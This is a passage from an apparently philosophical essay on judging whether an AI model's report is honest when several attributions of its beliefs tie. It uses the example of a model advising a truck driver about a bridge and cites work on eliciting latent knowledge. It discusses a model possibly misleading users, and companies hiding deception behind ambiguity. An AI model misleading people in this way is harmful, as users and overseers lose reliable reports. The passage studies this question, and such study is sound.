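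Two of the three attributions include this belief, but that is not a good reason to say yes. Two also include the belief that the county strengthened the bridge, and two include the belief that a strengthened bridge can carry the truck. Going by the majority would bring back all three clashing claims as the model's honest opinion, although no attribution includes all of them. The count is also arbitrary. If we split Good Work in two, according to whether the model dislikes the steep road or the noise in the village, there is no longer a majority against the bridge.

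We could instead call a report honest only if every best attribution includes the belief it expresses, which applies Lewis's cautious option to honesty. "The long road is safe" would pass, but "The bridge can't carry your truck" would not. Christiano and colleagues are similarly cautious about accusing a model, counting an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model knows better. They think this may be enough for safety, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

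The cautious rule has odd results, however. Each attribution gives the model a definite view about the bridge. If the model knows its own beliefs, then "I have a definite view about whether the bridge will hold" counts as honest, although neither "it will" nor "it won't" does. The modest reply "I have no view about the bridge" fails on every attribution. We also need a second rule for when a report is dishonest. If a report is dishonest only when it fails on every attribution, the model could tell the driver that the bridge is safe without being dishonest, because that report passes on Good Work. If failing on one attribution is enough, both yes and no are dishonest.

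Someone who finds this unsatisfying could make honesty relative to an attribution. The model's "no" is then honest relative to No Work and Poor Work and dishonest relative to Good Work. We would apply Friedl and colleagues' definition three times, each time with a different model of the agent's beliefs. This keeps the disagreement between attributions explicit and still constrains the model's reports as a group. If the model asserts all three conflicting claims, each is honest relative to two attributions, but no attribution makes all three honest.

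If honesty is relative to an attribution, the driver who wanted to know whether the model was honest with him gets a list of answers, one for each attribution, instead of a single answer. We also have no rule for converting one answer into another, as we have for Fahrenheit and Celsius. A company accused of building a deceptive model could often find some attribution under which its model had been honest. Relative honesty would then rule out little beyond contradictions and claims that the model doesn't believe under any attribution.

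We could also choose between tied attributions according to our purposes. Christiano and colleagues come close to this when they imagine an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its human overseers blame miasma, a kind of bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say that miasma was present, because that is how the overseers explain such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the overseers might see the same pattern of illness. This translation keeps the distinctions the overseers care about, though Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the example raises a philosophical problem.

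This works less well for the driver. An engineer who wants to understand the model's caution might choose Poor Work, while a lawyer for a customer whose delivery was late might choose Good Work, on which the model misled the driver. The same answer would then be honest under the engineer's choice and dishonest under the lawyer's. The company could reduce this problem by publishing its purpose in advance, but some purposes don't favor any attribution. For example, someone who only wants to predict the model's routes can use any of the three. And if the engineers chose Poor Work and trained the model to make reports that fit it, those reports would become new evidence for Poor Work, so the choice would have helped create the belief it was supposed to describe.

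The remaining response is that the question has no answer. There may be no fact about whether the model's "no" was honest, just as there is no exact day on which Caesar became bald. The "no" would then be neither honest nor dishonest, whereas the cautious rule counts it as not honest. If the tie really is indeterminate, this view seems the most accurate, because the other responses either make a distinction that the facts don't support or leave the driver's question unanswered.

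But developers who reward honesty would then have to leave the "no" out of training or score it on some other basis. A company whose model had misled people would also have an incentive to claim that the question had no answer, even when further tests might have broken the tie. The cautious rule is therefore safer for deciding whether to rely on a report, even if it defines honesty poorly.

Even if there is no fact about what the model believes, its "no" about the bridge is still true or false, and the driver can check with an inspector. The model could also tell him that its answers about the bridge conflict and that it sends heavy trucks along the long road. That statement would be true whichever attribution we chose. The experiment with biased coins by Pres and colleagues suggests that training can make a model better at describing its own behavior.
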